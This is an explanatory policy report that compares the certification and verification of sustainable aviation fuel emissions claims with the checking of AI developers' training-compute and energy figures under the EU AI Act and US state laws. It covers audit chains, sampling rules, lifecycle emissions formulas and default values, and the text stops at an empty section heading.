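# What the Certification of Sustainable Aviation Fuel Can Teach About Verifying AI Developers' Compute and Energy Reports

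## What do fuel certificates and AI compute reports claim, and who requires them?

Sustainable aviation fuel (SAF) is jet fuel made from waste, crops or captured carbon that meets set emissions and sustainability rules. Refineries make most of it today by treating oils and fats with hydrogen, and a process that starts from alcohol is emerging, according to *Improvement opportunities for policies and certification schemes promoting sustainable biofuels* (Muisers, Klerks and colleagues, 2024), a study for the International Energy Agency's bioenergy programme. Like fossil jet fuel, SAF gives off carbon dioxide when it burns. Its claimed advantage is lower *lifecycle emissions*, the greenhouse gases from every counted stage of the fuel's life, from growing crops or collecting waste to burning the fuel in an engine. Regulators express the total in grams of CO2-equivalent per megajoule of energy,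 where CO2-equivalent means the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same warming effect.

An airline cannot determine a fuel's emissions value by testing the fuel. The value depends on where the raw material came from and what happened to it on the way to the airport, which may have been months earlier and on another continent. Supervising authorities told Muisers and colleagues that it is almost impossible to check even whether a vegetable oil is used or fresh. The fuel comes with a document, called the proof of sustainability, that lists the batch's origin, quantity and emissions value.

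Companies that train large AI models produce figures with the same defect. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. *Training compute* is the total number of these operations used to train a model. Data-centre operators often count *chip-hours* instead, where one chip-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. A chip that can do at most 10^15 operations a second and spends 40% of this capacity on useful work (round numbers, for illustration) does about 1.4 × 10^18 useful operations in an hour. At that rate, a model with a training compute of 10^25 FLOP, a figure that matters in EU law, takes about 7 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for 29 days.

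A finished model does not show how much compute or electricity was used to train it. Two models of the same size can take very different amounts of compute because one was trained on far more data, and a customer who uses a model over the internet usually does not know its size either. A regulator who wants the compute or electricity figure has to ask the developer.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of fuel certification with compute reporting. This report draws on two separate literatures, one from energy agencies and fuel regulators and the other from AI lawyers and policy researchers, and no source in either endorses the parallel.

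### Certification and verification

People use "certification" and "verification" loosely, but what the fuel precedent can offer depends on the difference between them. Muisers and colleagues distinguish them by timing. In certification, which comes before a claim, an auditor evaluates a company's systems, policies and procedures and confirms that they meet an official standard. Verification comes after a claim, when an auditor decides whether a statement about past data fits the criteria and is materially correct, meaning right in everything large enough to matter.

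A firm that collects used cooking oil from restaurants gets a certificate after an auditor examines how it records deliveries, keeps its books and labels what it sells. The audit covers the firm's way of working, but not the oil it will sell in the future, which does not exist yet. Later, when a fuel supplier tells a government how many litres of SAF it delivered and with what emissions value, someone has to check the documents behind that statement. This check is called verification.

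A company also has more room to correct faults under certification than under verification, since it can change a procedure for the future but cannot change last year's deliveries. Certifiers told Muisers and colleagues that regimes that verify the full supply chain have more data available at the end of the chain. Where a regime relies on certification, each company passes only limited information to the next one.

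Under both the EU's renewable energy law and the UN's aviation scheme, auditors check each certified company in a supply chain, and a private firm verifies claims about the whole chain. The two checks are less independent than they look, because the verifier works from the earlier audit results. If one of those audits missed something, the verifier may well miss it too.

A training compute figure reports how many operations a past run took, and checking that figure is verification in the strict sense. Under certification, an auditor would approve the developer's meters, job logs and counting method before the run began. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's law makes either check a routine step for compute. Arguing that AI should have certification because fuel does therefore leaves unclear which check is meant. The difference matters because a developer with certified meters could still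 report a wrong total.

### Who asks for the fuel claim

Internationally, the requirement for fuel certificates comes from CORSIA, the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation. It is meant to hold emissions from international flights steady from 2020 onwards by having airlines pay for reductions elsewhere. According to ICAO, the UN aviation body that runs CORSIA, an airline can reduce the amount it must offset by claiming the emissions savings of eligible fuel. The fuel's producer must be certified by a scheme that ICAO's Council has approved. Each approved scheme sends ICAO a yearly report with information on every batch it certified. ICAO posts these reports on its website, beside a form that anyone can use to report a suspected breach.

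The EU's ReFuelEU Aviation regulation sets a quota for SAF, which started at 2% in 2025 and rises to 70% in 2050, when half of the SAF must be synthetic. The fuel must meet the sustainability criteria in a separate law, the Renewable Energy Directive. The same criteria apply when airlines account for their emissions in the EU's carbon market.

Britain also has a quota, and its rules clearly place the burden of proof on suppliers. Under the Department for Transport's *Sustainable Aviation Fuel Mandate* (2025), the guidance for the scheme's first year, anyone who supplies about 468,000 litres or more of aviation fuel a year must supply some SAF or pay a fixed price instead. Suppliers meet the obligation with SAF Certificates, which the government issues in proportion to the fuel's energy content and carbon intensity. Holders can trade them. An approved outside verifier must check the sustainability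 data before the government issues any certificates, and the administrator treats all fuel as fossil until the checks are complete. A supplier that fails to take reasonable steps to make its information accurate risks a civil penalty.

(The vocabulary is a trap here. A British SAF Certificate is a tradable credit that comes after verification. The certificate that an audit firm gives a refinery is something else.)

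Some of the pressure comes from customers. Producers in the United States told Muisers and colleagues that multinational companies ask them for the EU's proof of sustainability, which makes business harder for sellers with less access to EU-certified raw material. The interviewees also said some companies want the matching American credits retired so that nobody else can claim the same savings.

Under all of these arrangements, the seller wants the authority or the customer to accept its number. Without an accepted number, the fuel has no commercial advantage over ordinary kerosene, which is cheaper. The checker therefore has some power even before any fine is imposed, because withholding approval costs the seller money.

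### What the EU's AI Act requires

In the EU, AI compute figures appear in a technical file that developers keep and in a notification that some of them must send. No AI law uses the term "compute report".

The AI Act puts these duties on *providers* of general-purpose AI models. A provider is a company, based anywhere, that develops a model able to do a wide range of tasks, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rough test, under which the rules cover a model if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) on a large body of data takes about that much compute. There are exceptions for narrow models above this threshold and versatile models below it.

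Annex XI of the Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, lists the contents of the file, including the computational resources used in training (for example, the number of floating-point operations), the training time, and the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A provider that does not know its energy consumption may estimate it from the computational resources used. Agreement between the two figures is then no evidence that either is correct, because they will agree even when the compute figure is wrong.

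The provider keeps this file up to date and gives it to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory unit for such models, on request. National authorities have to go through the Office. Companies that build products on the model receive separate documents, which the European Commission describes as covering intended tasks, architecture, integration and training data, without mentioning compute or energy. Providers must also publish a summary, but it covers training content, so the public sees compute and energy figures only if the provider volunteers them. Companies that only use someone else's model don't have to keep such a file, because the energy duty applies only to providers, according to White & Case's *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act*.

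Developers of free and open-source models do not have to produce the technical file if the model's licence and published details meet certain conditions. They lose this exemption if the model is classified as having systemic risk, which can depend on its compute figure.

Article 51 of the Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Such a model is classed as having *systemic risk*, which the Commission's guidelines, as copied by PPC Land (2025), describe as risk that is specific to the most advanced models and can significantly affect the EU market. Once a model reaches the threshold, or it becomes clear that it will, its provider has to tell the Commission promptly and may take no more than two weeks. The notification must give the estimated compute and the method of calculation, according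 to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. This is the most familiar part of the Act for readers who know fuel certification, because the provider must give a public authority both a figure and its calculation without being asked.

The provider must then evaluate the model, including by having testers attack it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft. In its notification, the provider may argue that the model is less capable than expected for its compute. These extra duties stop applying once the Commission agrees. If it disagrees, they apply from when the model met the threshold.

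A provider that notifies because it expects to cross 10^25 FLOP is sending a forecast. Verifiers test statements about past data, so they cannot test the forecast until the training run ends. Before then, they could at most review the plan and the equipment for measuring the run's compute.

A fuel producer gains when an authority accepts its number, whereas a model provider near the threshold gains if its own count stays below it. The provider then has no notification to send, and there is no British-style rule that treats a model as risky until somebody has checked it. The Commission can still designate a model because of its capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This makes understating compute less useful to the provider, but designation depends on the Commission or the panel noticing the model.

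Compute also determines whether a company that modifies another firm's model takes on a provider's obligations. It becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. To apply that rule, the company needs the original figure, but the original provider has no duty to publish it and the Commission's list of information for downstream companies doesn't include it. The company may therefore have to estimate the figure.

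### The documentation form and the missing energy rules

Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text that providers can use to show that they comply. Providers that don't use it must persuade the Commission that their own means of compliance are adequate. The Code comes with a Model Documentation Form, whose topics include computational resources during training and energy consumption during both training and inference (running the finished model), according to the law firm AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signatories keep old versions of the form for ten years after the model goes on the market, which helps verifiers, who need records made at the time.

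Crosses beside each item on the form mark its intended readers, who may be the AI Office, national authorities or downstream companies. According to the copy in IBF Solutions' *Model Documentation Form*, downstream companies get their items without asking, while the authorities get theirs only after the AI Office sends a request that gives its legal basis and purpose.

The rules for reporting energy are less developed than those for reporting compute. The Commission has asked standards bodies for rules on the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models, but they have not delivered them. *Energy and resource efficiency*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, concludes that detailed requirements for documenting energy use do not exist yet. The Commission has also put off its own rules on energy reporting. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act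 secondary legislation* (2026), citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex, lists them among the items the Commission "de-prioritised" for the year, though it was unclear whether that ruled out adoption in 2026. Two providers can therefore report energy use by different methods, and unlike fuel auditors, who have a rulebook, a verifier would have no agreed criteria for checking either figure.

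The same note made a review of the compute threshold a priority. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technology changes. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP within months, and that by spring 2026 experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. If many models easily exceed the threshold, their exact compute figures matter less, because a provider at ten times the threshold can miscount by half and still be above it. Exact figures still matter for models near the threshold, wherever the Commission sets it.

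### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Office promised to be patient during the first year with companies that had signed the Code. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

EU legislators delayed other parts of the Act in 2026, which has caused some confusion. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the deadline for most high-risk AI systems, such as those the Act lists for their sensitive uses, to 2 December 2027. As Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, it did not change the August 2026 date for general-purpose models. The compute and energy duties also remain in place.

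Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3% of a provider's global turnover or €15 million, and that refusing an information request is a separate offence. The Commission can also evaluate models and restrict their access to the market. These powers help it obtain a figure, but they don't ensure that the figure is correct. In November 2026, a group of civil-society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament complained about this in an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk's summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), they argued that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' self-declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them, with compute use as one example.

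### California and New York

The two American state laws use a threshold ten times higher, 10^26 operations, and apply it differently. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The text archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The definition of a frontier developer also covers a company that has started training and intends to use that much compute, so the law can apply before the company reaches the threshold.

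When a frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report with its website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize its risk assessments, say how far outside evaluators were involved, and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. None of these requirements covers compute or energy. The developer calculates its own compute to learn whether the law applies, and no provision requires it to show anyone the calculation.

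Readers can infer little from which developers publish a framework, because the major ones were already doing so voluntarily before SB 53, as the legislature noted. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and it forbids large developers from misleading others about how they follow their own frameworks. Neither prohibition explicitly mentions misstatements of training compute.

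New York's RAISE Act now sets nearly the same thresholds as California's law. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. The earlier version had both the 10^26 threshold and a requirement that the computing had cost more than $100 million. The amendments dropped the cost requirement to match California, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. This made verification slightly harder, because spending leaves invoices that financial auditors know how to check. Auditors also know how to check the $500 million revenue threshold for large developers, which New York shares with California.

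Large developers must register with New York's Department of Financial Services by 1 January 2027, and registration opened in November 2026. They must also publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). None of these duties in itself requires developers to file a compute or energy figure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amended law gives the Department broad authority to write rules, so the Department could perhaps ask for one. The state's Attorney General set up a unit in November to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois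 has its own law, SB 315, which starts in 2027.

One passage in California's statute addresses outside verification. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Among other factors, it must consider "external verifiability", so that parties other than the developer can verify the definitions.

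## Who certifies a batch of sustainable aviation fuel, and what does the auditor examine?

Fuel regulators already have to arrange the "external verifiability" that California wants its officials to consider, and they do it through private audits that begin with raw material such as a restaurant's waste oil. Suppose that oil becomes jet fuel, an airline claims the fuel under CORSIA, and every seller on the way uses International Sustainability and Carbon Certification (ISCC). ISCC is a *certification scheme*, an organisation that writes audit rules and has audit firms apply them. Most of the rules described here come from *System Basics* (ISCC, 2021), a document that supported ISCC's application to ICAO. According to ICAO's *CORSIA SCS evaluation* page, ICAO keeps these files as a historical record, so ISCC may have changed some details since.

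### From the restaurant to the aircraft

The restaurant, which ISCC calls the *point of origin*, does not need a certificate. Instead, someone there signs a self-declaration for the company that picks up the oil. In the EU version of the form, from ISCC (2025), the signatory confirms that the kitchen used the oil to cook food for people, that the deliveries contain nothing else, and that nobody deliberately altered the oil to make it count as waste. The restaurant must keep its records for five years after the declaration expires, and auditors may visit without notice.

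Most restaurants will probably never see an auditor, because sites below a monthly threshold get no routine visits. The EU form has a box to tick if the site produces five tonnes or more a month, and a kitchen would have to throw out about 180 litres of oil a day to reach that. On the CORSIA form, from ISCC (2024), the threshold is ten tonnes. Under the 2021 CORSIA rules, auditors visit a sample of the sites that average at least ten tonnes a month. For the EU scheme, collectors list their sources above five tonnes on the *ISCC Application*, a form from the audit firm SCS Global Services. For a smaller restaurant, the evidence is a signature and the collector's own pick-up records. A dishonest collector could therefore add fresh oil and attribute it on paper to hundreds of small suppliers, none of them due a visit.

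The collector is the first company that must hold its own certificate. Certificates last 12 months, so an auditor visits the site every year and works through ISCC's checklist. The checklist covers general record-keeping, the collector's emissions data, and the bookkeeping that lets certified and other oil share a tank. The collector has 40 days to correct any faults. If it can't, it gets no certificate and the audit firm reports the failure to ISCC.

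ISCC treats waste oil as high-risk because some laws reward it more than other raw materials. New companies in such supply chains get a second visit six months after the first certification, according to TÜV NORD's *Description of the certification procedure*.

With each delivery, the collector sends a sustainability declaration that gives the raw material, country of origin, quantity and emissions data. The buyer looks up the collector's certificate on ISCC's website, confirms that it was valid on the day of dispatch, and checks that the declaration is complete and consistent. The buyer may then accept the oil as sustainable.

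The seller writes the declaration, and the auditor does not sign it. EU law treats the *proof of sustainability* the same way. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/996* (2022) defines it as a company's own declaration about a specific quantity, based on the company's certificate.

The audit is more demanding at the refinery, because ISCC requires every processing plant to be audited individually rather than sampled. *Sustainability Certification Guidelines and Ad-hoc Support* (Chiaramonti and Prussi, 2025), a guide for the EU's aviation safety agency, lists the records an industrial site must keep for five years, including suppliers' certificates, purchase and delivery documents, production records, stocks, sales and conversion factors (how much product a tonne of raw material yields). An auditor can compare these records to work out whether the refinery sold more certified fuel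 than its certified oil could have produced.

The auditor also examines the emissions value. According to BM Certification (2022), an audit firm, a refinery that uses an official default value must show that the value matches the production route. If the refinery calculated its own value, the auditor checks that the calculation is complete, accurate and in line with the prescribed method. The auditor must also confirm that any waste feedstock meets the definition of waste. The auditor gives an opinion with *reasonable assurance*, the stronger of the two standard levels. Errors in volumes or emissions values become material at 5%, which is 100 tonnes of fuel in a 2,000-tonne batch.

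Traders and storage firms between these sites also need certification, but because they do not change the product, auditors check only their management and custody records. Trucks and ships need no certificate, because the companies at either end document the journey. The other large scheme, the Roundtable on Sustainable Biomaterials, has a similar rule in its EU procedure, which requires tracking whenever material is processed or changes owner (RSB, 2025).

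The last site certified under CORSIA is the one that blends the new fuel with fossil kerosene. According to Hermira Herranz's *CORSIA Eligible Fuels Certification*, the scheme's audits end there, and the ordinary CORSIA process for monitoring, reporting and verifying airlines' emissions applies from then on. The airline receives the batch number and mass, the producer's name, the date and place of production, the feedstock and the conversion process. If the airline bought the fuel through a broker, guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, also calls for the broker's details, to complete the record of custody from producer to blender.

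### How a sample stands for the group

Sampling is also common for farms and for rented storage tanks. The group rules from ISCC (2021), in *Group Certification*, fix the number of members that an outside auditor must check each year:

s = r × √n

Here n is the number of members and r is a risk factor that the auditor sets at 1 for regular risk, 1.5 for medium and 2 for high. Fractions round up. For 100 similar farms at medium risk, the auditor has to check 15. If one fails or refuses the audit, the sample doubles to 30, and a further failure doubles it to 60, and so on up to the whole group. Members that fail have to leave the group. The auditor must draw at least a quarter of the sample at random and picks the rest mainly by risk, but may also choose members close together to save money.

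For waste, n counts only the producers above the tonnage threshold. If a collector has 2,000 restaurants and 16 of them produce more than ten tonnes a month, the auditor visits four if the risk is regular or eight if it is high. ISCC justifies this by saying that the risk of fraud at this level depends mainly on how much waste a site generates.

Suppose that 5 members in a group of 100 cheat, that the auditor chooses whom to visit at random, and that every visit to a cheat exposes it. Ten visits then find at least one cheat 42% of the time, and twenty visits 68%. In a group of 10,000 with the same 5% of cheats, the 100 visits required by the square-root rule are almost certain to find one. If only 5 of the 10,000 cheat, the chance drops to about 5%. So the rule is good at detecting widespread cheating in a large group but poor at finding a handful of cheats, who matter less to the total unless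 they are big.

Besides the outside audit, the group's head office must inspect every member once a year with its own trained staff, and the outside auditor evaluates how well it does this. In a waste chain, the head office is usually the collector, which makes its money by selling the oil it inspects.

### Who approves the schemes and the auditors

The audit firms, or *certification bodies*, must sign an agreement with the scheme and be accredited under the international standard ISO/IEC 17065, which means a separate organisation has formally approved their competence. A company that wants a certificate chooses its own audit firm from the scheme's list. ISCC trains the auditors, receives their completed checklists and publishes the certificates, along with lists of withdrawn and fake ones.

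To get ICAO's approval for CORSIA, a certification scheme submits its rulebook and other documents, some of them confidential, to a technical group called the Sustainability Certification Schemes Evaluation Group. Hermira Herranz, who helps lead the group, explains that it reviews the scheme's governance, its expertise, and its requirements for auditors and fuel companies. If the group is satisfied, it drafts a recommendation. ICAO's environmental committee has 30 days to comment on the recommendation but does not approve it. The ICAO Council makes the decision. A different working group writes the requirements that schemes must meet.

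ICAO's *CORSIA Approved Sustainability Certification Schemes* (2026) lists four schemes. ISCC and RSB have been approved since November 2020, and the ICAO Council widened their approvals in June 2023, after CORSIA's pilot phase. The Council added ClassNK, a Japanese organisation best known for classifying ships, in October 2024, and Bonsucro in June 2026. Bonsucro may certify only fuel made from sugarcane.

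The schemes certified nine batches totalling 1,542 tonnes in 2022 and 112 batches totalling 209,178 tonnes in 2024, although ICAO had not yet approved the 2024 figures when Hermira Herranz reported them. ICAO can use the schemes' yearly reports to check airlines' claims against certified batches. This check would expose a claim for a batch that never existed, but it would not detect a false origin for a real batch.

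The EU has a parallel system, in which the European Commission recognises *voluntary schemes*, usually for five years. Chiaramonti and Prussi counted 18 of them in July 2025. Most of the eligible fuel sold in the EU is certified through these schemes because every member state accepts their certificates. EU rules forbid any one interest group from dominating a scheme's decisions and require audit firms to be accredited and independent of the companies they audit.

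It is less clear who supervises the schemes once they are recognized. Chiaramonti and Prussi write that the Commission does not supervise how the schemes function, yet the 2022 regulation has an article headed "Supervision by the Member States and the Commission". According to EU Reporter, the Commission has been revising that regulation to make fraud harder and planned to finish the text in early 2026. In August 2026, the gas industry association Eurogas (2026) was still recommending what the revised version should contain.

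Muisers and colleagues warn that having many schemes could lead to a race to the bottom, because fuel companies are likely to choose the one with the least strict requirements.

### One link each, or the whole chain

In the European model, the restaurant's collector, the refinery and the trader may all have different auditors, each of whom sees only one link in the supply chain. California's Low Carbon Fuel Standard, which rewards suppliers of cleaner fuels with credits, works differently. A state agency, the California Air Resources Board, wrote the certification standard and validates applications itself, with public consultation. Private auditors then verify transactions and claims along the full supply chain.

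Fuel companies told Muisers and colleagues that audits differ between the United States and Europe. They described American auditors as engineers who visit often, stay long, check physical calculations and follow the whole supply chain. European auditors spend less time, check the accounts and cover only part of the chain. Producers in the United States also demand documents for the entire chain because they are liable for compliance and risk large fines or prison, whereas a European company that cheats risks losing its certificate. These are the impressions of companies with an interest in the matter, but they fit what supervisors said about auditors in the EU, who are overworked and may end up evaluating files in bulk. One company reported that an auditor approved its emissions calculation one year and a different auditor rejected the same calculation the next.

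The December 2024 study compared five policy frameworks: the EU's Renewable Energy Directive, CORSIA, California's standard, Brazil's RenovaBio programme and the tax credits in the US Inflation Reduction Act. The researchers first listed possible weaknesses with other experts, then asked certifiers, supervisors and industry representatives whether these occurred in practice. The interviews confirmed six weaknesses: poor or opaque data, conflicting emissions targets and methods, unclear classification of raw materials, differences in how certification and verification work, uneven auditor skills, and openness to misuse. The researchers and a group of experts then rated how well each framework limits each weakness, from +/– (least) to ++ (most).

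| Framework | Data | Emissions methods | Raw materials | Certification and verification | Auditors | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive | +/– | ++ | +/– | + | +/– | +/– |
| CORSIA | + | ++ | + | +/– | +/– | +/– |
| RenovaBio | ++ | ++ | ++ | + | +/– | + |
| California | + | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ | +/– |
| US tax credits | ++ | + | + | ++ | ++ | + |

The two international frameworks do worst, mainly because they depend on many outside parties that have room to interpret the rules. Brazil's RenovaBio allows no private schemes. The country's petroleum agency sets the protocol and approves the inspection firms, and the programme accepts only a few raw materials, which makes them simple to classify.

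I would not lean hard on the individual scores, though. 

The scores reflect expert judgement, much of it from a workshop of about 15 people in São Paulo, and nobody re-audited any fuel to test them. Some of the reasons given for the scores also don't fit the headings they appear under. California gets the top mark for auditors because it uses default values widely, which makes an auditor's job easier but doesn't show that the auditor is skilled. The US tax credits score highly for certification and verification, even though the study describes their system as still under development.

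California's low mark for misuse is more informative. The state accepts foreign raw materials and fuels that it cannot fully verify, such as renewable diesel made abroad from used cooking oil of several origins. Tracing the whole supply chain helps only where the verifier can inspect it. European supervisors also complained that they could not audit outside their own countries.

Germany has started to bar biofuel producers from its market if their country refuses to let in inspectors from BLE, a German agency, according to UFOP's *BLE publishes list of countries with access rights*, an article from a farm lobby that supports the policy. BLE publishes a list of the countries that let its inspectors in. When UFOP wrote, a bill to make the condition a legal obligation was before parliament.

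### Which layers a developer's report would need

An AI training run involves far fewer handovers than a batch of fuel. One company plans the run, schedules the jobs and writes the report. Auditors would have little need for the square-root sample, because the run doesn't start with hundreds of small suppliers. A data centre is more like a refinery, which gets its own audit. A document also doesn't have to follow the figure from owner to owner. The main exception is when a developer rents its chips, in which case the cloud company could issue something like a proof of sustainability, stating how many chip-hours it supplied for the run.

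Someone would still have to write the counting rules, and the EU does not yet have any for energy. Fuel needs private schemes partly because its suppliers are numerous and scattered. Few AI developers are above the legal thresholds, so a regulator could write the standard itself, as California and Brazil do for fuel. It would then not have to approve competing schemes, which would prevent the race to the bottom among them. The regulator would still need accredited auditors or public inspectors.

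A serious disadvantage of a short chain is that it leaves a verifier fewer independent records to compare. When a collector sells oil to a refinery, both companies record the sale, and anyone with access to both sets of books can compare them. A false entry therefore requires the other company to collude or fail to check. A developer that owns its data centres keeps both sets of books. Even a California-style verifier who followed the entire chain would see only that developer's records, and would have to find a second set elsewhere, such as from the electricity supplier or the chip seller.

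## How are a fuel's lifecycle emissions calculated, and where does the count begin?

An auditor who approves a fuel's emissions value checks the producer's arithmetic and records against a method that someone else wrote. The method includes a *system boundary*, which determines which activities count towards the total. ICAO sets this boundary for CORSIA fuels.

### The formula

ICAO's *CORSIA Methodology for Calculating Actual Life Cycle Emissions Values* (2025) gives the formula as:

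L = core value + induced land-use change − emission credits

A fuel's lifecycle emissions value, L, is measured in grams of CO2-equivalent per megajoule. It combines a core value, an estimate for induced land-use change and any optional credits. The core value is the sum of emissions along the fuel's own supply chain. The land-use estimate covers emissions from land that farmers clear, perhaps on another continent, because fuel producers have bought up a crop. For now, only fuel made from municipal rubbish qualifies for the credits, which are for avoided landfill emissions and for recycling.

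The core value has eight stages, which look different for a crop and for a waste:

| Stage | Palm oil | Used cooking oil |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Producing the raw material | Fertiliser, farm diesel | Zero by rule |
| 2. Harvesting or collecting it | Cutting the fruit | Pick-ups from restaurants |
| 3. Processing and extraction | Pressing the oil, methane from mill wastewater | Cleaning the oil |
| 4. Transport to the refinery | Counted | Counted |
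| 5. Conversion into fuel | Hydrogen, heat, electricity | Hydrogen, heat, electricity |
| 6. Transport to the blending point | Counted | Counted |
| 7. Transport from there to the aircraft | Counted | Counted |
| 8. Combustion | CO2 set to zero | CO2 set to zero |

The method counts SAF's combustion emissions as zero because plants took the carbon out of the air not long before the engine releases it. For kerosene, combustion accounts for about 74 of the 89 grams, and the other 15 or so come from extracting, refining and moving the oil. Fuel from used cooking oil has a total of 13.9 grams, so getting it to the aircraft causes about as much pollution as getting kerosene there. Practically all of its advantage comes from the zero for combustion in the last row of the table.

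Methane and nitrous oxide count too. ICAO converts a gram of methane into 28 grams of CO2-equivalent and a gram of nitrous oxide into 265, based on their warming effect over a century. Methane from a single site can add a lot to a fuel's total. Palm oil mills, for example, keep their wastewater in ponds that give off methane. One of the data sets behind ICAO's figures, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists 0.83 grams of methane per megajoule of oil from an open pond and 0.13 grams where the mill captures the gas. Multiplied by 28, the difference is about 20 grams of CO2-equivalent, more than the total for fuel made from used cooking oil.

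A refinery usually makes several products at once, so the method also has to divide the emissions among them. CORSIA divides them by energy content. If a plant emits a tonne of CO2-equivalent while making 80,000 megajoules of jet fuel and 20,000 of naphtha, each product is assigned 10 grams per megajoule. Dividing the emissions by price would give a different result. The method excludes emissions from building the refinery.

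### The saving against fossil fuel

The percentage saving compares the total with a fixed figure for fossil jet fuel:

saving = 1 − L / 89

According to ICAO's methodology document, *CORSIA Eligible Fuels* (2025), three research groups produced the 89-gram baseline. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated the emissions from extracting and shipping crude oil, the French institute IFPEN modelled refineries, and Argonne National Laboratory in the United States covered oil sands, shale oil and combustion. They combined the results using forecasts of how much oil would come from each source. The resulting world average rises only from 88.6 grams in 2015 to 89.4 in 2050. Airlines use 89 grams regardless of which crude their ordinary kerosene came from.

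The EU's Renewable Energy Directive uses a baseline of 94 grams, so a fuel with total emissions of 30 grams saves 66% by CORSIA's baseline and 68% by the EU's. Percentage savings are hard to compare unless their baselines are given.

### Cooking oil and palm oil compared

ICAO publishes *default values*, official figures for each combination of raw material and production process. The values below come from ICAO's *CORSIA Default Life Cycle Emissions Values for CORSIA Eligible Fuels* (2025). They are in grams per megajoule and apply to fuel made by treating oils with hydrogen.

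| Raw material | Core value | Land-use change | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used cooking oil | 13.9 | 0 | 13.9 | 84% |
| Palm oil, mill captures methane | 37.4 | 36.6 | 74.0 | 17% |
| Palm oil, mill does not | 60.0 | 36.6 | 96.6 | −9% |

To qualify for the lower emissions value for palm fuel, a mill must capture and burn at least 85% of the gas from its wastewater ponds. Otherwise, the fuel's lifecycle emissions are higher than kerosene's. CORSIA requires a saving of at least 10%, so palm fuel's eligibility depends on the state of the mill's ponds, which an auditor can inspect.

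These figures are from the June 2025 edition. ICAO's *CORSIA eligible fuels* page lists a newer edition from November 2025. When ICAO (2025) announced the November amendments, it mentioned a new value for fuel made from palm mill wastewater but no change to the values for cooking oil or palm oil.

### Default and actual values

A producer that uses a default does not have to measure its own emissions, but it has to add a set amount to some defaults. A refinery that processes used cooking oil with hydrogen made from coal has to add 5.7 grams, and one that also gets its heat from coal adds another 4.9. The total rises from 13.9 to 24.5 grams, and the emissions saving falls to 72%.

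The producer can instead calculate an *actual value* from its own data. It writes a technical report for the auditor that lists the energy and materials used at each stage, along with the emission factors and their sources. The certification scheme keeps the details and passes them to ICAO on request, in a format that lets someone else redo the calculation.

Producers may use an actual value only if they can show lower emissions than the default, or if their production route is new and has no default. A producer whose plant performs worse than the default can keep using the default.

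Suppose three refineries make equal amounts of fuel, with true emissions values of 10, 14 and 18 grams, and the default value is 14. The cleanest refinery reports 10 and the other two report 14. The average of the reports is 12.7 grams, while the true average is 14. All three refineries followed the rules, and an auditor would find nothing wrong with their reports.

More generally, each producer reports the smaller of its true value X and the default d. If the true values follow a bell curve centred on the default, with standard deviation σ, the average report is

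E[min(X, d)] = d − σ/√(2π) ≈ d − 0.4σ

The bias grows with the differences between plants. If plants typically differ from the average by 5 grams, the reports understate emissions by about 2 grams overall.

A regulator can reduce the bias by setting defaults well above the typical plant's emissions, which also gives cleaner producers a reason to measure their own. ICAO instead sets its core defaults by having one institution calculate a value and another check it. If their results differ by no more than 8.9 grams (a tenth of the baseline), ICAO takes the mid-point. If the gap is larger, the institutions align their assumptions or split the production route into two. The coal surcharges reduce the bias because they raise the figure for some of the plants whose emissions the default would otherwise understate.

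Producers can also sometimes choose between two official numbers, because an old default stays valid for some years after ICAO updates it. The general value for tallow (rendered animal fat) is 22.5 grams, and producers may use it for fuel made until the end of 2029. ICAO has since added a specific value for beef tallow, 29.7 grams. The saving is 75% with the older number and 67% with the newer one.

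The AI Act's option to estimate energy consumption creates a similar loophole, because a developer might prefer not to learn that its actual consumption is higher than its estimate.

### A number that no auditor can observe

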